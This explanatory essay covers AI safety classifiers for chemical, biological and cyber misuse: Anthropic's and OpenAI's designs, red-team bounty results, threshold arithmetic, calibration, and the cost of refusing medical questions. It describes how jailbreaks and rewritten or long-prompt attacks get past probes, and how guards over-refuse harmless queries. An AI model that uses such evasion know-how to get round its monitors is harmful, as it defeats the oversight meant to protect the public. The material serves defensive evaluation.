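The reported 40-fold reduction in computing is relative to the exchange classifier, which used the most computing of the four designs. Compared with the separate classifiers, the final system uses about 29 times less. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, while the 2025 system added 23.7%.

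The improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's reported 87% drop suggests. That figure compares the 0.05% flag rate with 0.38% for the 2025 system. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, under a policy that covered only chemical weapons. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their own comparison, it refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The exchange classifier and the earlier cascade both refused less than the final system does. Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but it is the share of all queries that the system would have refused, including any it was right to refuse.

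### What 1,700 hours of testing found

A low flag rate is of little use in a gate against weapons unless the gate also stops determined people. Anthropic tests its system by paying outsiders to break it. In the 2025 round, it invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer nearly all the forbidden questions in a domain. The company cares most about universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and help with only one of them doesn't get a novice far.

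The 2026 round followed the same pattern, with eight target questions about weapons. The researchers used language models to grade each answer against a list of the details that an unguarded model gives. An answer counted as harmful if it contained at least half of those details, and an attack counted as a serious failure if it got harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious failure, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak.

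That is the lowest failure rate of the four designs, but a rate calculated from one failure is very uncertain. If the final system were no better than the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts should have produced three or four serious failures on average. Even then, testers would find one or none about one time in nine, assuming the attempts were independent. The testers' questions and rewards also changed between rounds. The evidence therefore favours the final system but doesn't show how much safer it is. The test does establish fairly well that Anthropic made the safeguard far cheaper without an obvious loss of protection.

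Paid volunteers are not the most capable attackers. In the bounty programme for the earlier cascade, nobody found a universal jailbreak that gave answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

All of these results come from a policy that covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This is an unusually favourable case, because restricted content is rare in ordinary conversation and experts broadly agree on what it looks like. Medical advice has neither advantage, since people often ask health questions and the line between explaining a liver enzyme and diagnosing a patient is blurred. A classifier for medicine could use the same architecture, but it would probably flag more than one query in 2,000.

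### OpenAI's two tiers

Anthropic's probe looks for exchanges that seem harmful, while the first tier of OpenAI's cascade applies a simpler test that mainly identifies the subject. OpenAI describes the arrangement in *chatgpt agent*, the July 2025 system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards) for a model that could browse the web and carry out tasks. A fast topical classifier checks whether content is related to biology. If it is, a reasoning model places it in a written taxonomy, which determines whether the user may see it.

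The taxonomy has three main categories:

- biological weaponization, meaning help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use
- high-risk dual use, meaning help that would make a real difference to someone designing, modifying or spreading a self-replicating agent, even if the purpose is a vaccine
- low-risk dual use, meaning general explanations that would not directly enable laboratory work

This division of labour lets the first tier be crude. It can classify both a question about photosynthesis and one about modifying a virus as biology, and leave the hard distinction between them to a model that can reason about it.

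According to the card, OpenAI set the topical classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content, and it caught 96.0%. Its precision was 73.7%, so about a quarter of the content it passed to the reasoning model wasn't about biology. This used extra computing time but didn't cause refusals. The reasoning model had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%. OpenAI tested the classifier on text resembling everyday traffic and the reasoning model on deliberately hard cases, including attacks that an earlier version had missed. Multiplying the two recalls therefore wouldn't give a valid figure for the whole system. OpenAI said it had prioritised recall and accepted that the system would sometimes block safe uses.

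By mid-2026 the design covered cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry, and it had begun to use the main model's activations. OpenAI's system card for its GPT-5.6 models describes activation classifiers, which work on the same principle as Anthropic's probes. In higher-risk uses, if the activations suggest that the model is about to write something harmful, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check runs, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. On the two larger GPT-5.6 models, the first tier also uses activation classifiers alongside the older topical classifiers, and a flag from any of them sends the content to the reasoning model.

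The GPT-5.6 card reports only combined recall for the two tiers. On another set of hard cases, the system caught 94.8% of the biology examples and 81.6% of the cybersecurity ones. The lower figure for cybersecurity is unsurprising, because finding a software flaw looks much the same whether the person means to repair it or exploit it. For biology, recall was 87.7% on prompts and 89.7% on the model's replies, both below the overall figure. One check therefore probably catches some conversations that the other misses, which supports Anthropic's case for looking at the whole exchange.

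A developer's own recall figure depends heavily on which cases it chose. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has a test called BioTIER, which contains some requests it thinks a model should refuse and others it thinks a model should answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards refused only 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, even though the GPT-5.6 monitor had caught 94.8% of OpenAI's biology examples. Part of the gap must come from disagreement about which requests a model should refuse, and SecureBio noted that the answers Sol did give varied a great deal in risk. GPT-6 Astra, which kept the same two tiers, refused 82.9%, but it also answered fewer of the harmless requests (95.3%, against Sol's 99%).

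SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) also shows why a separate classifier is useful even when the main model already declines dangerous requests. OpenAI gave SecureBio versions of one model with different safeguards switched on. On one biology test, an early version without the separate classifiers rarely refused, a weakness that its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had not shown. Every version with the full production safeguards refused throughout. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers. A new model can fail to refuse requests that its predecessor refused, and a separately trained classifier is less likely to fail at the same time.

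### Classifiers that read the policy each time

In Anthropic's method, the written policy guides the creation of training examples, but the finished classifier does not receive the policy as input. To change a rule, as it did when it narrowed Fable 5's biology gate, the company has to generate new examples, train the classifier on them and recalibrate the threshold.

Some classifiers take a written policy as input every time they run. One is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a reasoning model that anyone can download. A developer gives it a policy and a piece of text, and it reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. The developer can change what the model flags by editing the policy, which is useful when rules change faster than a team can retrain a classifier, or when each customer wants different rules. The teen safety policies that OpenAI published as prompts suit this kind of model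 well, and a company that had to follow Brazil's new election rules could start with the text of the resolution. OpenAI describes the second tier of its own system as a specially trained reasoner similar to gpt-oss-safeguard.

A reasoning model is slower than a fine-tuned classifier because it has to work through the policy before it gives a result, and the user waits in the meantime. The classifier can score each token as it appears.

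A model that reads a written policy may also be less accurate than a fine-tuned classifier. Sharma and colleagues compared their fine-tuned classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they gave plain instructions, instructions to reason step by step, or instructions with 32 worked examples. The fine-tuned classifiers blocked the most attacks, added the fewest refusals and cost the least to run. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the fine-tuned classifiers used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, which accounts for some of the difference in cost. Sonnet was also a general-purpose model with no special training in applying policies, whereas OpenAI says its reasoner has such training. The result is a good reason to fine-tune a classifier for a stable, high-stakes policy such as the one on chemical weapons, but it is weaker evidence of how a model built to read policies would perform.

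A cascade makes a slow classifier practical by running it only on the traffic that the first tier passes to it. The benefit depends on who uses the system. Most conversations on a general chatbot have nothing to do with biology, so they never reach OpenAI's reasoning model. At a biotechnology company, nearly all conversations would reach it, and staff would wait for the slow check on almost every message.

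## Where should the threshold be set?

A classifier's score has no effect until a developer sets the threshold at which the gate blocks a query. If blocking a harmless query is as bad as answering a harmful one, the gate should block any query that is more likely to be harmful than not. In gated subjects, one mistake is usually much worse than the other, so the best threshold can be far from 50%. A short formula gives the best threshold when the concern is that somebody could misuse a correct answer, and a similar formula covers answers that could be wrong.

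### When somebody could misuse a correct answer

Suppose a query has probability p of being harmful. If the gate stops it, there is a 1 − p chance that the query was harmless, and the cost is C_FP, the cost of a false positive. If the gate lets it through, there is a chance p that it was harmful, and the cost is C_FN, the cost of a false negative. Stopping the query is the cheaper choice on average when

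(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the gate should stop a query when the probability of harm is above one half. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%, and if it is 10,000 times as bad, to about 1 in 10,000. A gate with that last threshold correctly stops some queries that are almost certainly harmless.

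Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version that also allows for the costs of correct decisions. Multiplying every cost by the same number changes none of the decisions, so only the ratio matters. A developer therefore has to say how many needless refusals it would accept to prevent one biological attack, but doesn't have to put a dollar value on the attack. Elkan also advises measuring every cost from one baseline, such as the user's position before the system responds. A developer who counts an answer's value as a gain when the gate lets a harmless query through, and again as a loss when the gate stops it, doubles C_FP and roughly doubles the threshold.

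The consequences of a decision can differ from case to case. In Elkan's example, a card company gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent purchase and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent purchase and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate one. The company should therefore refuse a $100 purchase when the chance of fraud is above about 15%, but a $10,000 purchase when it is above about 2%. The same arithmetic justifies separate thresholds for domains with different stakes.

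### When the answer could be wrong

The rule for errors comes from research on pattern recognition. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out when a recognition system should decline to classify something. Let q be the chance that an answer is right, L the loss from a wrong answer and a the cost of abstaining. Answering has an expected loss of (1 − q) × L, and abstaining always costs a. The system should answer only if

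q > 1 − a/L

If the penalty is 1 for not answering and 5 for a wrong answer, the system should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. If the penalty for a wrong answer rises to 100, it needs to be at least 99% sure.

The two formulas differ slightly because abstaining does some harm even when the answer would have been wrong (the patient still leaves without a correct one), while stopping an attacker does none. The difference is negligible when an error or a miss does far more harm than a refusal.

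Raising the required confidence means answering fewer questions. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes this trade-off in terms of coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk, the average loss on those it answers. Plotting one against the other gives a risk-coverage curve. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 medical questions, a model has a 99.5% chance of being right on each of 500 questions, 95% on each of 300 and 70% on each of the other 200.

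| Policy | Coverage | Wrong answers, as a share of answers given | Total cost if L = 5 | Total cost if L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 7.8% | 388 | 7,750 |
| Answer if at least 80% sure | 80% | 2.2% | 288 | 1,950 |
| Answer if at least 99% sure | 50% | 0.5% | 513 | 750 |

The 80% policy has the lowest overall loss when the loss per error (L) is 5, and the 99% policy has the lowest when L is 100. Choosing by error rate alone would always favor the strictest policy, even though at L = 5 it leads to a greater overall loss than answering everything.

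*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a confidence threshold to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", which rewards guessing. Under the proposal, the instructions would state a confidence target, t. A correct answer would still earn 1 point and "I don't know" would earn 0, but a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so a model raises its expected score by answering only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

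This is Chow's rule on a different scale. Abstaining scores 1 point less than a correct answer, so a = 1. A wrong answer loses that point and also incurs the penalty, so L = 1 + t/(1 − t) = 1/(1 − t). Substituting these values into 1 − a/L gives t. The 80% target corresponds to a penalty of 4 points, and the 99% target to a penalty of 99.

Kalai and colleagues say that penalties should ideally reflect real harms, but they consider this impractical because harms depend on the problem, the application and the users. This objection is strong for a general test but weaker for a gate, which a company builds for a known product and usually for one domain at a time. A harder problem is getting a model to follow a stated target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier method that put the target in the prompt failed to teach models to behave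 differently at different targets. The paper presents a training method meant to fix this by having the model itself decide whether to answer at each target. Without such training, a developer needs a separate confidence score and a gate that compares it with t.

### Ten million exchanges

Harmful queries are so rare that even a very good gate mostly stops harmless ones. Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million exchanges and the base rate of harm is 1 in 100,000, so 100 exchanges are harmful. A gate with 95% recall catches 95 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.05%, about the share of real traffic that the probe-based system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged, it also stops about 5,000 harmless exchanges. Only 95 of the roughly 5,095 exchanges it stops are harmful, a precision of just under 2%.

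The gate stops about 53 harmless exchanges for every harmful one. Whether that means it is broken depends on how bad each kind of error is and on the results the developer could get by moving the threshold. The table below counts the harm from one false alarm as 1, and its two stricter settings are invented.

| False positive rate | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmless exchanges stopped | Precision | Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 | Total cost if a miss costs 10,000 |
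|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 0 | – | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.05% | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% | 10,000 | 55,000 |
| 0.2% | 98 | 20,000 | 0.5% | 22,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.5% | 99 | 50,000 | 0.2% | 51,000 | 60,000 |

If missing a harmful exchange is as bad as stopping 1,000 harmless ones, the gate with 2% precision is the best of the four. If a miss is as bad as stopping 10,000, that gate is too lenient, and the best setting has 0.5% precision. Raising the share of harmless exchanges stopped from 0.05% to 0.2% stops 15,000 more of them and catches three more harmful ones, or 5,000 stopped for each one caught. Raising it again to 0.5% stops another 30,000 and catches only one more. The choice of threshold depends on this ratio at each step, which overall precision doesn't show. Low precision is still a problem if a person has to review every stop.

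With a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 means the gate acts only on queries at least ten times as likely as the average to be harmful. Elkan gives a formula for adjusting probabilities when the base rate changes, which is simplest in terms of odds. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on examples half of which are harmful, and it gives a query a score of 0.91, or odds of about 10 to 1. In real traffic the starting odds are 1 to 99,999 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds that this query is harmful are about 1 to 10,000. The gate should therefore act on scores of about 0.91 or higher. If the developer treated the scores as real-traffic probabilities and set the threshold at 0.0001, the gate would stop almost everything.

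*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind researchers chose a threshold for probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for misses, and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The last weight was the lowest because the researchers considered it acceptable to stop one of these questions occasionally.

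These weights count one percentage point of false positives ten times as heavily as one percentage point of misses. How they weigh a single miss against a single false alarm depends on the base rate. If 1 in 100,000 prompts is an attack, then in 10 million prompts, one percentage point of false positives is about 100,000 false alarms, and one percentage point of misses is one missed attack. The weights then treat one miss as equal to 10,000 false alarms. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the ratio would be only 100. Anyone who sets weights this way without estimating the base rate doesn't know how many false alarms they are treating as equal to one miss.

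The researchers first gave misses a weight of 1, then changed it because too many attacks got through. For the probe design they selected, the change cut misses on short attack prompts from 16.7% to 8.6% and raised false positives on ordinary prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%. If 1 in 100,000 prompts is an attack, the new weight catches eight more attacks in 10 million prompts and raises about 49,000 more false alarms, or roughly 6,000 for each extra attack caught. The trade is worthwhile if a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, but not if it is as bad as 2,000, the ratio implied by the first weighting.

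### Which curve to look at

Developers often compare classifiers with an ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. When harm is rare, the part of the curve that matters lies very close to the left edge. Suppose two gates each catch 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges, but one stops 5,000 harmless exchanges and the other stops 100. Their false positive rates are 0.05% and 0.001%, which are too close to tell apart on an ordinary ROC plot. On a precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall, the two gates are far apart because their precision is 1.9% and 49%.

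Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, show the effect with 20 cases. Their example classifier has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%. If ten of the cases are positive, its precision is 60%. If five are, its precision falls to 33%, but its point on the ROC plot does not change. The baseline on a precision-recall plot is the base rate, because that is the precision of a gate that stops queries at random. In the example of 10 million exchanges, the base rate is 0.001%, so a precision of 1.9% is more than 1,800 times better than chance.

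The *area* under the precision-recall curve, a common single-number summary, can be a poor way to rank classifiers. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that this area increases most when a classifier corrects mistakes among its highest-scoring cases, whereas the area under the ROC curve increases equally for every such correction. When misses could do serious harm, a developer should care most about harmful queries with low scores, because those get through. Correcting these mistakes increases the area under the precision-recall curve the least. Using this area can also favour improvements for whichever group of users has the higher base rate. A developer who knows roughly where the gate will operate can avoid both problems by comparing the classifiers' recall and precision at that point.

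### What a good fallback changes

So far a false positive has meant that the user loses the whole answer. If the gate sends stopped queries to a fallback model, the user loses only the difference between the two answers. Suppose an answer is worth v to a harmless user and the fallback keeps 90% of that value. C_FP drops from v to 0.1v. If a miss costs 10,000v, the threshold drops from about 1 in 10,000 to

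0.1 / (0.1 + 10,000) ≈ 1 in 100,000

A fallback that keeps 90% of the value justifies a threshold about ten times lower, while one that keeps half the value justifies only halving it. This is one reason to use a wide safety margin when the fallback is capable, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

The calculation assumes that the fallback is useless to an attacker. If it gives attackers 90% of the help, as it does harmless users, then stopping a harmful query prevents only a tenth of the harm. Stopping a harmless query also loses only a tenth of the benefit, so the threshold doesn't move. A fallback justifies a stricter gate if it is nearly as good for harmless users but much worse for attackers. That is plausible when a patient asks about a liver enzyme, because a weaker model can explain the result well. It is less plausible for a virologist, whose legitimate question may need the same expertise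 as an attacker's.

The 90% should also be averaged over queries with scores near the threshold, because those are the ones that a change in the threshold affects. A fallback might keep 99% of an answer's value across all traffic but only 40% for advanced questions near the threshold, in which case the developer should use the 40%.

When the concern is errors, a good fallback lowers a, the penalty for abstaining. If a patient instead gets a reliable leaflet that is nearly as useful as an answer, a might fall from 1 to 0.1. With L = 100, the confidence the model needs before answering then rises from 99% to 99.9%. The fallback has to be at least as reliable as the answer it replaces.

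In the first stage of a cascade, a false alarm uses a little more computing but removes nothing from the answer, so C_FP is close to zero and the threshold should be very low. Cunningham and colleagues set the first-stage threshold of one cascade to flag the vast majority of attacks from their own testing, and relied on the second stage to limit refusals.

### Scores that are not probabilities

Both formulas need a probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. A score is calibrated if, for instance, 90% of the queries that score 0.9 are harmful. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models, which are language models trained to screen prompts or answers. The researchers grouped each model's predictions by confidence and averaged the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. The lowest average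 gap for any model was 14.4 percentage points for prompts and 11.4 for answers. On prompts written to get around safeguards, one model, WildGuard, classified well but had a gap of 34.9 points. Errors of that size would be far larger than a threshold of 1 in 10,000.

However, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule requires knowing only which side of the threshold a probability falls on. If the threshold is 0.8, it doesn't matter whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A classifier can therefore greatly exaggerate probabilities and still support good decisions, if it ranks queries correctly. For such classifiers, Elkan recommends finding the threshold by experiment.

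*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, describes a way to do this that starts from the ROC curve. Adapted to a gate, it says to keep lowering the threshold as long as

extra recall / extra false positive rate > (C_FP / C_FN) × (harmless queries / harmful queries)

If missing a harmful query is 10,000 times as bad as flagging a harmless one, and there are about 100,000 harmless queries for every harmful one, the right-hand side is 10, so each extra percentage point of false positives has to bring at least ten points of recall. In the table for 10 million exchanges, raising the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.2% brings 20 points of recall per point of false positives. Raising it further to 0.5% brings only about three, so the developer should stop at 0.2%. This calculation uses measured error rates and an estimated base rate, so the developer doesn't have to treat the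 score as a probability.

A single threshold may still not suit every kind of query if the scores are biased in different ways. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. This is a second reason to set a separate threshold for each domain, and it would apply even if all domains had the same stakes.

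No choice of threshold helps if a classifier ranks queries poorly or hardly ranks them at all. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard that reasons before it gives a verdict and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. When limited to a false positive rate of 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. A guard that gave only a label had smoothly spread scores, and a simple correction cut its calibration gap from 4.3 percentage points to 1.5. A reasoning model may still judge hard cases better, as in the second tier of OpenAI's cascade, but a developer can't adjust its strictness by moving a threshold if nearly all its scores are at zero or one.

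A guard's default setting may also be wrong for the company that installs it. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that the guard model Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.8% of harmless items and missed 34.5% of harmful ones, while WildGuard flagged 13.1% of harmless items and missed 10.9% of harmful ones. Part of that difference comes from how well the two models classify, and part from how strict they are. Whether either setting is right depends on how serious each kind of error is and how common harmful items are.

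### Putting a price on a catastrophe

A company may reasonably say that it can't price a pandemic, even as a multiple of annoyed users. Abbas and colleagues take that view of severe clinical errors and set a ceiling on their probability instead. A ceiling leads to the same kind of gate. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare three ways to set up the problem for a system that can abstain:

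- put a price on abstaining and minimise the total cost
- cap the selective risk and answer as many questions as possible
- fix the coverage and make the selective risk as low as possible

All three problems provably have the same form of solution, which is to answer when the expected loss is below a threshold and abstain when it is above. They differ only in how the threshold is found.

For misuse, the corresponding approach is to fix a tolerable false positive rate and get the highest recall possible within it. Anthropic does this. Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations and compared how many attacks got through. Using the same refusal rate made the comparison fair, since a classifier could otherwise look more robust just by refusing more.

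*ConformalGuard* (2026) gives a statistical guarantee for a limit of this kind. It uses a sample of legitimate inputs to set a threshold that controls how often new legitimate inputs trigger the gate. In tests on public collections of emails, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, the method cut the false positive rate from 4% to 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. If 2% of emails were malicious, the method would prevent about 25 false alarms for each additional malicious email it missed, which could easily be a bad trade for an office worried about ransomware.

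The guarantee covers only false positives. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), which also sets a threshold from safe examples alone, warns that this puts no limit on misses. It also shows that with m safe examples, the true false positive rate exceeds the target by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)), with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, that margin is about 1.4 percentage points, which is far too loose for a target of 0.05%. Reducing the margin to 0.05 points would take more than 7 million examples. The bound is cautious, and a large chatbot has that many harmless exchanges, but a hospital's assistant may not.

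Fixing a false positive rate also implies a judgment about how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, but leaves it unstated. A company that chooses 0.05% over 0.2% in the table for 10 million exchanges has decided that catching three more harmful exchanges doesn't justify stopping another 15,000 harmless ones. Its decision makes sense only if a miss is less bad than 5,000 false alarms. The company can work out this figure for any setting and ask whether it would defend it in public. For a catastrophe, its estimate of how bad a miss is may be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, but it can still rule out many settings. A company that thinks a miss is as bad as 10,000 to 100,000 false alarms knows that 0.05% is too low, even if it can't say exactly what the rate should be.

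### Attackers who adapt

The objection I find hardest to answer with arithmetic is that attackers respond to the gate.

Elkan's adjustment for a new base rate assumes that harmful queries become more or less common but otherwise look the same. Attackers rewrite their queries until the scores are low, which breaks that assumption.

Kramár and colleagues measured how much error rates vary with the type of prompt. At a threshold chosen on short prompts, their selected probe missed 8.6% of short attacks, 26% of attacks spread over several turns, and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story. A simpler probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks buried in very long prompts. False positive rates can shift just as badly without any attacker. One design stopped 1.1% of ordinary short prompts but 82% of harmless long ones.

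Even if recall stays at 95%, it gives less protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true figure could be much lower, but recall per exchange still overstates protection against a persistent attacker. Kramár and colleagues caution against gates that decide borderline cases at random, though this is sometimes optimal in theory, because an attacker could resubmit the same query until the gate let it through.

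Because harmless users are numerous and mostly don't adapt to the gate, a developer can measure the false positive rate on recent traffic, including long prompts and new products, and reset the threshold when the rate drifts. But the developer has to estimate recall from attacks that people are actively trying to improve, and should treat the estimate as an upper limit, since real attackers may find something the testers didn't.

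When testers find an attack that scores low, lowering the threshold enough to catch it also stops every harmless query that scores higher. For example, if a tenth of ordinary queries score higher than the attack, the gate would have to stop all of them too. Retraining the classifier on the attack can raise the attack's score without changing the scores of most harmless queries.

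## What is lost when the system does not answer?

Both formulas for setting a threshold include the loss from leaving a harmless question unanswered. That loss varies widely because it depends on what the person would have done with the answer and what they do without it. Decision theorists call the difference the value of information, meaning how much better a person can expect a decision to turn out with an answer than without one. *The Value of Information in War*, an essay on decision analysis, credits Ronald Howard, a Stanford professor, with developing the theory in 1966. By this measure, an answer that changes no decision has no value. The measure leaves out the value of satisfying curiosity or putting someone's mind at rest, but it suits a patient who wants to know whether to see a doctor.

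### A decision about going to hospital

Suppose a patient feels unwell and has a 10% chance of being seriously ill. Going to the hospital means a loss of 1, counting money, time and trouble. Staying home means no loss if the illness is minor and a loss of 20 if it is serious. Without advice, the patient should go, because the average loss from staying home is 0.1 × 20 = 2, compared with 1 for going.

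Now suppose a chatbot gives advice that is 90% sensitive and 90% specific. It tells 90% of seriously ill patients to go and 90% of the others to stay home. A patient who follows it faces these possibilities:

- There is an 18% chance that the advice is to go (9% with a serious illness and 9% with a minor one), which adds 0.18 × 1 = 0.18 to the expected cost.
- There is a 1% chance that the patient is seriously ill and stays home, which adds 0.01 × 20 = 0.20.
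- There is an 81% chance that the illness is minor and the patient stays home, which adds nothing.

The expected cost is 0.38, so the answer is worth 1 − 0.38 = 0.62.

If the advice is only 60% sensitive and 60% specific, it sends the patient to hospital 42% of the time and leaves a seriously ill patient at home 4% of the time. Following it gives an expected loss of 0.42 + 0.80 = 1.22, which is worse than the loss of 1 from going without asking. A visit is worthwhile whenever the chance of serious illness is above 5%. After the weaker advice to stay home, that chance is still about 7%, compared with about 1% after the stronger advice. The patient should therefore go whatever the weaker chatbot recommends, so its answer is worth nothing.

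Bad advice of this kind harms only the patients who follow it without knowing how weak it is, and they lose 0.22 on average.

If every loss were ten times as large, perhaps because the hospital is a day's journey away and the illness is deadlier, the good advice would be worth 6.2 and trusting the bad advice would lose 2.2. Higher stakes raise both figures, so whether a system should answer also depends on how accurate the answer is and what the person would do without it. The table below keeps the loss from a visit at 1 and changes only the loss from leaving a serious illness untreated.

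| Cost of staying home while seriously ill | Value of the 90% advice to someone who would otherwise choose well | Value of the 90% advice to someone who would otherwise stay home | Loss to someone who trusts the 60% advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 1.62 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 4.32 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 0 | 8.82 | 3.42 |

As an illness becomes very dangerous, a patient who would otherwise choose well gains less from advice that is 90% reliable. They would already be protected by seeing a doctor, and the advice is no longer reliable enough to justify skipping the visit. But a patient who would have stayed home gains more from the advice as the danger grows. Refusing to answer therefore does the most harm to people who would do something dangerous without an answer.

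### What people can find out elsewhere

A person whose question the system refuses can usually look for the answer somewhere else. Suppose a web search turns up advice that is 80% sensitive and 80% specific. Following it leaves the patient with a loss of 0.66, which is 0.28 more than with the chatbot's better advice. The loss from refusing is therefore 0.28 plus the time spent searching, rather than the 0.62 it would be if the patient had no other advice. The same subtraction applies to misuse, since an answer adds little danger if an attacker could find it in a library.

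In a poll by the health research organisation KFF, cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on seeking care, 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. How much such people lose when the system does not answer depends on what other help they can get. Someone who lives near a clinic has a good alternative. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) argue in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* that in poorer countries, where clinicians are scarce, a model's advice is more likely to replace professional care than to supplement it.

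People also have some medical knowledge before they ask. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a review of earlier studies, found that laypeople chose the right level of care 47% to 62% of the time on average, depending on the study. Language models averaged 58% to 70%, so even a patient who followed a model's advice perfectly might not gain much.

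### An Oxford trial with 1,298 people

The most direct evidence of how much chatbots' answers help ordinary people comes from a randomised trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

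The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. Each participant read up to two scenarios, chose what to do and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants but named a relevant condition significantly more often, 47% of the time according to The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human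 bottleneck*.

Because the control group could use its normal sources, the trial roughly measures what a chatbot's answer adds to what people can learn elsewhere. That added value was about zero for choosing what to do and negative for identifying the illness. However, the trial counted all wrong choices equally, so calling an ambulance for a cold counted the same as staying home with a brain haemorrhage, although the hospital example shows how much the consequences can differ. The trial also measured only accuracy, not whether a chatbot saved people time.

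To find where the models' knowledge was lost, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out necessary information, though in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models still named a relevant condition in roughly 66% to 73% of all conversations, about twice as often as participants put one in their final answers. Conversations mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions, of which only 34% were correct, and participants were not much better than chance at picking out the right ones.

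Small differences in wording also changed the model's advice. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar terms, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Ordinary testing would not have revealed these problems. Models sometimes scored above 80% on relevant exam questions while the people using them succeeded less than 20% of the time. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients did better than real people, and their results barely predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. A developer who estimated the value of an answer from exam scores or simulations would therefore overestimate how much help users lose when the system refuses.

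### Replies to the trial

In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, OpenAI said its current models were significantly better at health questions than the one in the trial, which it had retired, and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Ethan Goh of Stanford pointed out that people may behave differently when they ask about their own health instead of a made-up case. Bean said chatbots should ask questions as doctors do, so that users don't have to write a perfect description.

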